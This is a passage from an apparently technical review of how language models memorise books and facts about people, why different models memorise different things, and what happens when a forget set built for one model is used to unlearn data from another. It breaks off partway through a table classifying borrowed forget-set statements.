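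Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie within at least one extractable target. For *The Alchemist*, coverage was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B but 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Coverage also differs between models trained on the same copy of a book. For the first Harry Potter book, which was in the training data of all three of the following models, coverage with the extraction threshold raised to 1% was 91% in Llama 3.1 70B, 25% in Llama 1 65B and 0.4% in Pythia 12B. Newer Llama models generally memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size, so a company with several generations of one model family cannot assume that they have memorised the same text.

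The models do overlap on famous passages. The seven largest had all memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations that many websites repeat. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still complete lines from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that another book quoted. The free-recall results were similar, in that models gave the same birth date and nationality but differed on rarer items.

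### Five facts about 200 people

Audits of personal data more closely resemble a removal request. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models on 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. It covered the five most common properties of people in Wikidata: occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship. The audit phrased each fact in eleven ways, such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris", and compared the true value with 100 false ones, such as other cities.

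The raw likelihood of a sentence would mostly reflect how common the value is, since a model finds "Paris" likely for anybody. Staufer therefore subtracts what the model would expect for a generic person and for people with similar-looking names ("Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe"). At the setting Staufer used, the generic person cancels out of the formula, and the score for person $h$ and value $v$ reduces to

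$$s(h,v)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v),$$

where $\tilde h$ ranges over the similar names and NLL is here a sum over the sentence. The score is high when the real name makes the sentence much less surprising than the look-alikes do. A phrasing succeeds if a true value outranks all the false ones.

For the lesser-known people, the success rate was 22.4% in LLaMA 3.1-8B, 13.5% in Mistral-7B, 11.7% in Qwen3-8B and 6.9% in Mistral-Small-24B. Mistral-Small had memorised none of the five facts about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, compared with only three people for LLaMA 3.1-8B. By this measure, a forget set made of these facts would be useless for Mistral-Small for nearly half of these people.

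The measured memorisation rate depends more on how strictly one counts than on the model. Under the strict count, the rate for well-known people was 38.8% for LLaMA 3.1-8B and 29.0% for Mistral-7B. When Staufer counted a fact as memorised if any one of the eleven phrasings succeeded, LLaMA's rate rose above 80%. (Staufer describes the strict rate both as the share of phrasings that succeed and as requiring all eleven, but the rise is large on either reading.) Some of the rise is due to chance, but most is due to phrasing. With one true value among 101 and eleven independent attempts, a model that knew nothing would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, and more often for people with several occupations or languages.

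The lenient count is arguably the right one for a removal request. Staufer points out that data counts as accessible under European data protection law if somebody can retrieve it by reasonably likely means, and rewording a question is an ordinary thing to do. But Staufer published only a rate for each model, so two models with rates above 80% could differ on few facts or on up to 40% of them.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, in 104 statistical tests, found no significant difference between questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia wording and questions in more natural language. This seems to contradict the finding on phrasing, but the tests compared overall distributions of scores, which can stay the same while scores for individual facts rise and fall. Staufer's results may also differ because some of the sentences are awkward ("holds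 a diplomatic passport of") and a fact had to succeed against 100 competitors. A developer could reasonably conclude that sensible rewording won't change a model's average much, but that testing one phrasing is not enough to rule out that the model knows a particular fact.

Five properties also give only a limited description of a person, and a model could guess some of them. A name often indicates gender and suggests language and citizenship, but scrambled look-alikes may not provide the same clues. This matters more for people with little or nothing written about them. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the audit to closed models such as GPT-4o and extended it to 50 attributes. In all eight models tested, the strength of the associations distinguished famous people from invented ones. They then ran the audit with 303 residents of the European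 Union, and GPT-4o generated 11 of the 50 attributes with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken.

Staufer and Morehouse say that such answers could be plausible inferences instead of memories. They note that accuracy stayed high for less common traits such as blue eyes, but blue eyes would also be a good guess for someone with a name typical of northern Europe. If two models make the same guess from a name, they will agree on a fixed test about a person whom neither has memorised. Putting the guess in a forget set would be odd, since the model would have to unlearn a general pattern about names. The person may not care whether an answer was inferred or memorised, and 72% of the participants wanted some control over what models associate with their names.

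### Stored facts and retrievable facts

Low scores in these audits do not show whether a model never stored a fact or failed to retrieve it, and a developer who borrows a forget set needs to know which. A fuller list from another model helps if the developer's model has stored the same facts, but much of the list does not apply if it never stored them.

*Empty Shelves* tries to separate storage from retrieval by behaviour alone, which makes it possible to include closed frontier models. Its authors filtered their questions with web search instead of one model's memory, so the test avoids RWKU's bias. Each model made eight attempts at every question $q$, and $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. For a fact $f$, the definitions are

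$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q\in E_f,\; g(q)>0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q\in Q_f,\; g(q)>0.5.$$

$E_f$ contains two prompts that start with the Wikipedia text, about 100 words, leading up to the fact. One stops just before the answer and the other ends with a question. $Q_f$ contains four questions without that text, two direct and two reversed. If the page says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where the band played its first gig, and a reversed question asks which band played its first gig there.

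The definitions create some of the gap between storage and recall, since a model needs to pass only one of two tests to have encoded a fact but all four to know it. If a model passed each test with an independent probability of 0.9, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, without any real difference between storage and recall. This is not far from the reported results for frontier models, which encoded 95–98% and failed to recall about a quarter to a third. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because questions about the same fact are not independent. There is also a gap on direct questions alone, where GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 74% on reverse questions.

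Models had no trouble with reverse questions in multiple-choice form, so they seem to hold the connection in both directions but have difficulty producing it in reverse. This affects forget sets like those of Li and colleagues, whose questions have the target's name as the answer. These are mostly reverse questions, because a biography usually mentions the person before the facts about them. A model that fails one may still give the fact when asked about the person by name.

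High storage rates also limit how much two frontier models can differ in what they store. If each has encoded at least 95% of the same set of facts, both must have encoded at least 90% of the set. Recall can overlap much less, since two models that each recall two-thirds of the facts could have as little as a third of the set in common. Frontier models therefore store nearly the same facts from Wikipedia, and most of the differences in their answers about these facts must come from retrieval.

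Gemini 3 Pro had encoded most facts even from obscure Wikipedia pages: 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth of pages, compared with 99.5% from the most viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least viewed pages and 84.6% from the most viewed. For the woman with a single Wikipedia article, a frontier model may well have stored most of the article's facts but fail to recall many of them. But the test covers only Wikipedia, and facts from a local newspaper or an old forum post could be present in one model and missing from another.

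Smaller models also differ in what they store. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Two models that each lack 23% of the facts might have as few as 54% in common. Staufer's results suggest that Mistral-Small also lacks stored facts. When Staufer gave it hints from the Wikipedia pages of five of the lesser-known people, it still produced only generalities. Staufer suspects that its developers filtered or deduplicated the training data. Most unlearning experiments use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results may exaggerate how much frontier models differ in what they store.

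Retrieval can also differ between models that have almost certainly stored the same facts. Staufer compared the base version of LLaMA 3.1-8B with the version tuned to follow instructions. The tuned version did better on four of the five properties, but its rate for gender fell almost to zero, perhaps because of safety training. Such tuning is unlikely to have added the birthplaces of 200 people to the model or erased their gender from it. A developer who built a list from the tuned version alone might leave out gender, although the fact is probably still in the weights.

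Models of similar size also vary in how well they use what they store. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were almost equally accurate when they gave their most likely answers, at 22.1% and 22.7%. But Gemma had a far larger gap between what a classifier could read from its internal states and what its outputs showed. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, and gave "Volvo", which also counts as correct, only 0.012. It never produced the fuller answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked that answer first. A list made from ten of Gemma's answers would probably have named BMW, while a list from another model might have named Volvo.

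Verbatim recall also depends on cues. Cooper and colleagues measured coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B at about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But more context does not always help. When Staufer put other true facts about a person before each test sentence, the success rate fell in every model.

Thinking before answering makes more facts retrievable. In *Empty Shelves*, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for thinking had encoded but could not recall directly, with the largest gains for rare facts and reverse questions. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning lets models correctly answer simple questions they would otherwise practically never get right. Using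 reasoning to build a forget set carries a risk, because the same paper found that a false statement in the reasoning makes a false final answer more likely.

Which facts a model can recall can also change after the forget set is finished. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. By default, the models did not reason in the way that best helped them recall facts, but reinforcement learning could teach them to reason better for this purpose. If a developer leaves a fact out of the forget set because the model cannot recall it, the model may therefore be able to recall it after its next round of training.

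## Why models trained differently remember different things

Li and colleagues attribute the differences between their three graphs of Taylor Swift to training data and architecture. They tested neither, and LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and GPT-4o differ in both, as well as in tokeniser and post-training. Separating the causes requires models that differ in only one respect. Researchers have trained such models, but most were small, and most of the work used invented people or tested word-for-word recall. The cause affects how much unlearning data a developer can reuse. If two models differ because one saw more text about a person, that model's list of facts may simply be longer. If they differ by chance, even retraining the same model would change the list.

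### How often a fact appears

The best evidence on repetition comes from *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same English web text. For one model in each pair, they added book passages, test questions and biographies of invented people to the training data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that easily memorised texts would not cluster at the high counts. Each templated biography gave a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and random ID.

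The table shows how well each of two models' losses separates biographies the model was trained on from biographies it was not. Both models were trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the probability that a biography from the training data has a lower loss than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies in the training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
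|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A single copy was almost undetectable, while 64 copies were easy to detect even in the smaller model. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could supply the facts. In an 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for nearly perfect accuracy when the prompt included the rest of the biography, but accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name.

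The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so the effect depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus. This dilution is probably weaker for real people than in the experiment, because a developer who collects five times as much web text will usually collect more pages about those people too.

Natural text shows a similar pattern. Much of this research uses Pythia, an open family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 94% of the sequences memorised at the 6.9B scale occur at least once per 5 million training examples, or at least about 29 times over a run of 146 million. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared mathematical texts that Pythia-1.4B had learned in a similar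 way during fine-tuning. The median overlap with the rest of the fine-tuning data was 4,700 for the memorised texts and 35 for the others.

A model can see a document many times without retaining all of it. In the *Hubble* biographies, email addresses were easy to recover with every kind of prompt, but occupations were much harder. When the prompt gave only the name and nationality, the models picked the right occupation from a list less than half the time, although they were nearly perfect on most other attributes at high repetition. Facts near the end of a biography were also generally harder to retrieve with a short prompt.

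The number of wordings a model sees also matters. Wei and colleagues trained another 8B model on paraphrases of the biographies. When the prompt contained every other fact and the model had to choose the missing one, it scored 89%, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. But when the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better if the facts were repeated many times in training. A 1B model trained on paraphrases could not generate the facts. A pop star's birth date appears on the web in many wordings, whereas the facts about a woman with one Wikipedia article may exist mainly as copies of that article. Even if a model had seen both equally often, a new question would probably elicit the pop star's birth date more easily.

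### Competition for space

A fact can also go unlearned because other text takes priority. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, treat a model as having a limited capacity $M$, which training fills with whatever lowers the loss most. Suppose facts make up a share $r$ of the training data and each fact comes up with probability $p$ within that share. Storing one more bit of a fact lowers the total loss by $rp$. If the loss on web text follows the usual power law, $C+AM^{-\alpha}$, then one more bit spent on web text lowers the total loss by $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$. Storing the fact pays off only if

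$$rp>(1-r)\,A\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

Below this threshold an ideal learner does not store the fact at all, and the threshold falls as the model grows.

Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing web text with biographies of invented people, each with five attributes. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about the 1.28 million people when the biographies made up 30% of the data, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

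This seems to conflict with *Hubble*, where 16 copies were enough, but the *Hubble* model was far larger, had far fewer invented people to learn, and did best with prompts that supplied most of the biography. Lack of capacity does not explain the failures. Gu and colleagues cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li that put capacity at about 2 bits per parameter. That would give the 410M model 640 bits for each of the 1.28 million people, several times what a date and four choices from fixed lists should need. Gu and colleagues argue that using the capacity for web text lowered the loss more.

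The theory implies that a small model can learn more biographies when it is trained on fewer, and the experiments confirmed this. Removing three-quarters of the biographies at random raised the 410M model's accuracy from near zero to 23.5%, apparently because it learned nearly all of those that remained. When Gu and colleagues removed only 37.5%, accuracy stayed near zero. Whether a small model learns one woman's birthplace can therefore depend on how many other people its developer included, even if the number of pages about her stays the same.

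Adding short lines with just a name, birth date and occupation to Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people also had large effects, with the biographies' overall share of the data held fixed. Lines amounting to 10% of the biographies' length made a 410M model learn four times as many facts, and 30% raised this to about twenty times. Two developers could both train on Wikipedia and get very different results if only one of them added condensed versions.

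### Duplicates and scattered copies

Most developers remove duplicates from their web text, but they define duplicates differently. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much the definition can matter. The researchers trained a 1.6B model and found 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens that it could complete when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed 40% of them. When they deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the model completed only 1%.

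Many of the surviving sequences had near-duplicates in the data, and others were lists or counting patterns that a model can continue without having seen them. A developer who removes only exact duplicates therefore leaves much of the repetition in place, while one who filters the same crawl more strictly ends up with text repeated a different number of times. However, Liu and colleagues deleted all copies, while deduplication normally keeps one. They also measured recited text, and deduplication should affect facts less, because ten differently worded articles that all give a singer's birth date are not duplicates.

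Jha and colleagues searched training corpora for the songs and books in CleanSlate and found copies widely scattered. In the mix used for Olmo 3's midtraining, a late stage of training on selected data, runs of at least five consecutive words from "Never Gonna Give You Up" cover 94.2% of the song and come from at least 147 documents. Runs of 25 words or more cover 56.4%. Parts of the lyrics turned up in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review. For the median work in the collection, the search retrieved 119 documents.

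Songs released after the training mix was compiled can also contain text that appears in it, because they quote older work. About 20% of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matches the mix in runs of at least seven words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A model could complete those lines without having been trained on the song.

The passages with the most copies in the training data tend to be the ones a model can recite, such as choruses. Jha and colleagues call this overlap diagnostic rather than causal, and a result in *Hubble* supports their caution. In that paper, Wei and colleagues expected models to memorise passages from popular books more easily than those from obscure ones, since popular books are discussed more online. They found no noticeable difference in the 1B models and only a slight one in the 8B models. Facts may behave differently, because an article that discusses a book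 without quoting it still repeats the author's name. Jha and colleagues' method searches for exact matches, so it would miss most of that repetition and undercount how often a fact about a person appears in the training data.

### When the model saw it

Models can also lose memorised facts as training continues. Wei and colleagues trained 1B-parameter models in which all the added text appeared within one quarter of the run. The finished model had not memorised the text if it appeared in the first quarter. When the text appeared in the last quarter, the model memorised more of it than a model trained on the same text spread across the whole run.

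*Pythia* (2023) found the opposite, that a sequence's position in the training data does not affect whether a model memorises it. The most likely explanation is that *Pythia* studied a shuffled corpus, where copies of a repeated passage appear throughout training, while in *Hubble* the copies stopped before training ended. However, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found that data order and learning rate both influence memorisation in the Pythia models. Order probably makes little difference to whether a model memorises a celebrity's birth date, which recurs constantly, but it could matter for a fact from a source that one developer uses early and another saves for midtraining.

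Dates also matter, because a model cannot memorise an event that happened after its developer collected the data. The stated cutoff is only an upper limit. The effective cutoff, the date up to which a model is well informed about a topic, can be earlier, because text about an event keeps accumulating for years. But some text spreads very fast. Morgan Wallen's song "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and Jha and colleagues found all of its lyrics in the January 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public snapshot of the web. Some runs of 50 words had more than 10,000 matches. Two models with cutoffs a month apart could therefore differ completely on a new song while agreeing on the singer's early career. A forget set built for the older model would need additions for the newer one, but the difference in cutoffs would not require changes to the older facts.

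### Size and architecture

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that larger models memorise more of the same corpus. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues asked whether larger models memorise the same sequences as smaller ones, plus others. They gave each Pythia model the first 32 tokens of its training sequences and counted a sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly.

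| Smaller model | Share of its sequences that the 12B model also memorised | Share of the 12B model's sequences that it memorised | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% | 0.20 |
| 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% | 0.39 |
| 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% | 0.53 |
| 2.8B | 90.9% | 65.8% | 0.62 |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% | 0.72 |

The 12B model memorised most of the sequences that the smaller models did. Within one family trained on one corpus, a list drawn from the largest model would therefore cover most of what the smaller ones recite, while a list drawn from a small model would leave a lot out. The 6.9B model memorised about 90% as many sequences as the 12B model, so their overlap would have been about 0.90 if the 12B model had memorised all of the 6.9B model's sequences, but it was lower.

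*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* found that memorisation in the 12B model is predictable from the 410M model. The two models may still memorise different sequences, because the result is an average, over many sequences, of how strongly models memorise text from different points in training.

Gu and colleagues found that the frequency threshold for learning a fact falls as a power of model size. They measured an exponent of 1.15, roughly in line with the 1.28 their theory predicts. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. *Hubble* suggests that size has a weaker effect. Judging by the loss on biographies, the 8B model needed perhaps a third or a quarter as many copies as the 1B model, whereas an exponent of 1.15 implies about an eleventh. The two experiments use different measures, so the direction of the effect is more certain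 than its magnitude.

Gu and colleagues also tested real facts with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from Wikidata. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject comes up on the web, and looked for the popularity above which a model answers 60% of questions correctly. In Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, this threshold generally fell as the models grew, but at a different rate in each family. Gu and colleagues attribute the differences between families to architecture and training data, the same untested explanations that Li and colleagues gave. Page views measure how popular a person is, not how often a particular fact about her appears, so this method gives the same estimate for a singer's birth date and her middle name.

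There is much less evidence that architecture itself affects memorisation. Wei and colleagues trained three models with about 1.2 billion parameters each but with 8, 16 or 32 layers, and the deeper ones memorised slightly more. The experiment did not isolate any other architectural feature.

The tokeniser might also affect which facts a model memorises, but this is an open question because all the *Hubble* models use the same one. Liu and colleagues show that changing a sentence's capitalisation can leave it with almost none of its original tokens, so a name that is one token in one model could be four in another, and its spelling variants could look unrelated.

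### Chance

Models with the same design and training data still memorise different things. Liu and colleagues used the filtered data to train five 1.6B models that differed only through chance, such as how the data were shuffled. Each completed between 60,035 and 66,077 of the deleted sequences, a fairly stable total, but the models completed partly different sets. The first two both completed 49,606 of the same sequences, a Jaccard overlap of 0.67.

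This is slightly lower than the overlap of 0.72 between the 6.9B and 12B Pythia models. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues had removed exact copies, so the two figures come from different kinds of text. But the Pythia models also started from different random weights, and without a repeated run of the 12B model, it is impossible to tell how much of their mismatch is due to size. The Taylor Swift comparison has a similar limitation.

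van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured the effect of chance on answers to questions. They trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, up to 410 million parameters, and compared these with the original version. Only the initial weights and the order of the data differed. On two multiple-choice science tests, accuracy barely varied between versions of a given size, but their agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5. With four equally popular options, that means giving the same answer about 62% of the time. These models are small and often guess, so larger ones would probably agree more.

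Estimating which texts a type of model tends to memorise takes many models. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) ranked training texts by how much a model's performance on each text depends on having trained on it. Rankings from two separate groups of models began to converge only when each group had 192 models. Some of the disagreement between smaller groups is measurement noise, but it is still a reason to be careful with any conclusion based on one copy each of three models.

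### Changes after pretraining

Post-training can change a model's answers without removing the stored facts, as with the LLaMA model that almost stopped giving people's gender after instruction tuning. Jha and colleagues likewise report that base models tend to recite more than their instruction-tuned versions, and suspect that alignment training discourages recitation. But post-training is not the only reason a model may not produce a fact it has stored. The *Hubble* models, which had no safety training, could pick an invented person's random ID from a list and could generate it when given the rest of the biography. Given only the name, they continued with a generic statement.

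### Which causes matter most

Frequency relative to the rest of the corpus has the strongest support, because Wei and colleagues assigned it at random and other studies point the same way. Model size has the next strongest, with large and consistent effects in models trained on identical data. Competition from other text has effects at least as large, but mostly in small models whose training data contained far more biographies than a normal corpus would. Timing clearly matters when a fact stops appearing in the training data, and chance clearly matters for individual items, but neither has been measured in large models on facts about real people. The evidence on deduplication is indirect. Architecture has the weakest support, with only one small effect. Li and colleagues' explanation is therefore well supported for training data but hardly supported for architecture.

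Together, these causes should lead models to share often-repeated facts and differ on rare ones. The exact training mixture, model size or random seed can determine whether a model learns a fact near the threshold, but models will learn a fact far above all their thresholds regardless of these differences.

Liu and colleagues' five runs show this pattern in recited text. Of the deleted sequences, 23% were completed in all five runs, compared with the roughly 1% expected if every sequence had the same 41% chance of completion in each run. A simple statistical model fits the counts to within half a percentage point. In it, 20% of the sequences are always completed, 35% have a 60% chance of completion in each run, and 45% are never completed. Other mixtures might fit as well, but any of them would have to include a group that is completed consistently and a large group that depends on chance.

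The core of facts that models share depends on which models are compared. For two small models, it may hold little more than a celebrity's birth date, nationality and best-known songs. Gemini 3 Pro had stored most facts even from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, so the core for frontier models probably includes most of what Wikipedia says about someone with only a single article. These models should differ mainly in rarer material, such as a local newspaper story that only one developer collected.

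## Experiments with forget sets that do not match the model's knowledge

If models memorise the same best-known facts about a person but different rarer ones, a forget set built for one model will only partly fit another. Suppose a developer lists 100 facts about a singer for model A and reuses the list on model B. B has memorised 80 facts about her, and 50 of them are on the list. Half of the list is then facts that B has not memorised, and the list omits 30 of the 80 facts (37.5%) that B has memorised.

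Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) named both problems in *Confess What You Know*. Under-unlearning happens when the forget set omits facts the model knows, so they are not removed. Out-of-knowledge unlearning is training a model to forget facts it never learned. Both can occur without a forget set borrowed from another model, because a woman who writes her own removal request cannot see what the model has memorised about her.

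The size of each problem depends on the two models. In *Empty Shelves*, Gemma 3 had encoded 77% of the tested facts at 27 billion parameters and 15% at 1 billion. If a developer used everything the larger model had encoded as the forget set for the smaller one, at least 80% of the set would be facts the smaller model had not encoded. A forget set built the same way from the smaller model would omit at least 80% of what the larger one had encoded. For two frontier models that had each encoded 95% of the facts, both figures would be about 5% at most, although forget sets built from what the models openly recall could differ more.

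### Requested, omitted and unknown facts

Kim and colleagues studied the two problems with TOFU's invented authors. They chose 20 authors as targets and sorted 15 question-answer pairs about each author into three groups of five:

- requested facts, which the model learned and the forget set includes
- omitted facts, which the model learned but the forget set leaves out
- unknown facts, which the model never learned

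LLaMA-2-7B-Chat learned the requested and omitted facts through fine-tuning, along with all 20 pairs about each of the other 180 authors. Kim and colleagues then ran gradient ascent (GA) on it twice, each time for 60 steps without a retain set. The forget set contained only the requested facts in one run and also included the unknown facts in the other. The table gives the probability of the correct answers, adjusted for length.

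| Facts | Before unlearning | Forget set of requested facts | Forget set of requested and unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the forget set contained only the five requested facts about an author, five omitted facts about the same author faded hardly more than facts about unrelated authors (0.624 and 0.658). The omitted facts became less likely mainly because GA was damaging the model in general. If a borrowed list names a woman's birthplace and husband but not her employer, a similar run would probably leave her employer about as retrievable as a fact about an unrelated person.

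Adding the unknown facts barely helped to remove the requested ones, but it lowered the probability of correct answers about the other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. The gap between requested facts and facts about other authors shrank from 0.346 to 0.120, so much less of the forgetting was specific to the request. At step 36, the probability for the requested facts was similar in the two runs (0.442 without the unknown facts and 0.410 with them), but for facts about the other authors it was 0.749 without them and 0.485 with them. The extra damage therefore does not simply reflect more forgetting of the requested facts.

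The difference is much smaller in the text the model generates. At step 60, the ROUGE score for questions about the other authors was 0.640 without the unknown facts and 0.609 with them. For questions about real authors, ROUGE fell from 0.886 to 0.776 without the unknown facts and 0.750 with them. The probability of the reference answers about real authors started at only 0.058 and was 0.063 without the unknown facts but 0.004 with them. ROUGE may understate the damage, because wrong answers can still score well. The probability may overstate it, because the model could still give the right fact in different words. Unknown facts clearly did some harm, but how much depends heavily on the measure.

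### Why unlearning one fact affects others

A short derivation explains how a forget set can damage answers that have nothing to do with it. Let $L_D(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on the answers in a set $D$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. The gradient $g_D=\nabla_\theta L_D(\theta)$ gives the rate at which this loss rises as each parameter increases. One step of GA on the forget set $F$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the parameters to

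$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,g_F.$$

For a small step, the change in the loss on any other set $D$ is approximately the gradient of that loss times the change in the parameters:

$$L_D(\theta')-L_D(\theta)\approx\langle g_D,\theta'-\theta\rangle=\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle.$$

The loss on $D$ therefore rises by the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. The inner product multiplies the gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is large when the two losses respond strongly to the same parameters in the same direction, and near zero when they depend on different parameters. If $D$ is the forget set, the inner product is $\lVert g_F\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative, so GA always raises the loss on that set.

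To find out whether forgetting spreads from the requested facts $K$ to the omitted facts $O$, Kim and colleagues subtracted the effect on the facts about other authors, $R$:

$$E=\eta\big(\langle g_K,g_O\rangle-\langle g_K,g_R\rangle\big).$$

This value stayed near zero throughout the run, while the equivalent value for the requested facts rose sharply.

When the forget set also contains unknown facts $U$, its gradient is the average of the two groups' gradients, weighted by their sizes. The damage to $R$ then splits into two terms:

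$$\Delta L_R\approx\eta\,\frac{|K|}{|F|}\langle g_K,g_R\rangle+\eta\,\frac{|U|}{|F|}\langle g_U,g_R\rangle.$$

Both weights are one half in the experiment, as they would be for model B and its borrowed list. Kim and colleagues recomputed the inner products at every step and found that the one for the unknown facts was far larger. Their explanation is that a memorised fact gives GA something specific to remove, while the gradient for an unknown fact has no such target and so overlaps with the gradients for everything else.

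The unknown facts may also do more damage because GA pushes harder on unfamiliar answers. Its push on a token of probability $p$ is $1-p$, so a token at 0.1 gets 180 times the push of one at 0.995. This would make unfamiliar answers more damaging even if the direction of their gradients were no worse. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, had already used this kind of inner product to compare unlearning methods, and attributed GA's excesses mainly to the extra weight it gives to unlikely tokens.

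Wang and colleagues proposed weighting each token's loss by the model's probability for that token. If training treats this weight as a constant, the push becomes $p(1-p)$ and the ratio in the example falls from 180 to 18. They designed the weighting to stop GA from going too far and did not test whether it also limits the harm from facts a model never learned.

### How much of the damage comes from the mismatch

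GA does a lot of damage even when the forget set exactly matches the model's knowledge. When Kim and colleagues ran it on all 400 pairs that a TOFU model had learned about 20 authors, the probability of correct answers about other authors fell from 0.989 to 0.331, lower than in the run with the unknown facts. With a retain set added to the loss, it fell only to 0.843, so a developer who uses a retain set might also see less harm from a mismatched forget set.

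The same happens with real people. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), the forget set consisted of a model's own answers about individuals it had memorised well. Methods such as GA and NPO still cut the model's utility score from 61.38 to between 21 and 28 in most cases. So if a model deteriorates after unlearning with a forget set that wasn't built for it, its developer cannot attribute the damage to the mismatch without also testing a matched set.

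Kim and colleagues also examined three larger forget sets, each built in a different way from a TOFU model's own answers. In these sets, 54%, 68% and 91% of the items were outside the 400 original pairs, and the loss on other authors rose by 0.11, 0.31 and 3.53 respectively. Forgetting again failed to spread to omitted facts with any of them. The damage rises with the share of unknown facts, as the theory predicts, but the sets also differ in other ways. After the full GA runs, correct answers about other authors were less probable with the 68% set (0.368) than with the 91% set (0.527), which reverses the order. The 68% set probably led to many more updates, because it contained 4,000 pairs and the 91% set only 392.

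Those shares are also likely to be too high, because Kim and colleagues counted a match only if a single item covered a whole original answer. For an author born in Dhaka, Bangladesh, separate items about the city and the country did not match the original answer that gave both.

The three-group experiment used only one model and five pairs per group for each author. The forget set with unknown facts was twice as large as the other, and no run added the same number of known facts instead, so the extra variety may have caused some of the harm. The model had learned all the facts through fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues found that facts learned this way are more vulnerable, so the drop for the other 180 authors may overstate what would happen to facts about real people.

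Kim and colleagues also did not move a forget set from one model to another. Their unknown facts were withheld pairs about the same authors, in the same style as the rest. A forget set taken from another model could include that model's errors and phrasing, and some of the facts in it would be easy to guess.

### False statements the model produces itself

Errors in a forget set are different from facts the model doesn't know. Li and colleagues tested whether the errors a model makes when building its own forget set weaken unlearning. They used GPT-4 to label each item in MAGE's forget sets for RWKU's famous people as correct or incorrect. They then made forget sets with between 0% and 100% correct items and ran GA on each. The results barely changed, even when every item was false.

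This seems to contradict the finding that unknown facts cause damage, but the false items came from the model itself. Kim and colleagues count a statement as memorised if the model reproduces it consistently, whether or not it is true, because a user who asks about the person will see it either way. By that definition, the model may have memorised many of MAGE's false items. A borrowed forget set can contain four kinds of statement:

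| | The new model tends to produce it | The new model does not produce it |
|---|---|---|
| True | A fact both models have memorised | A fact only the original model has memorised |
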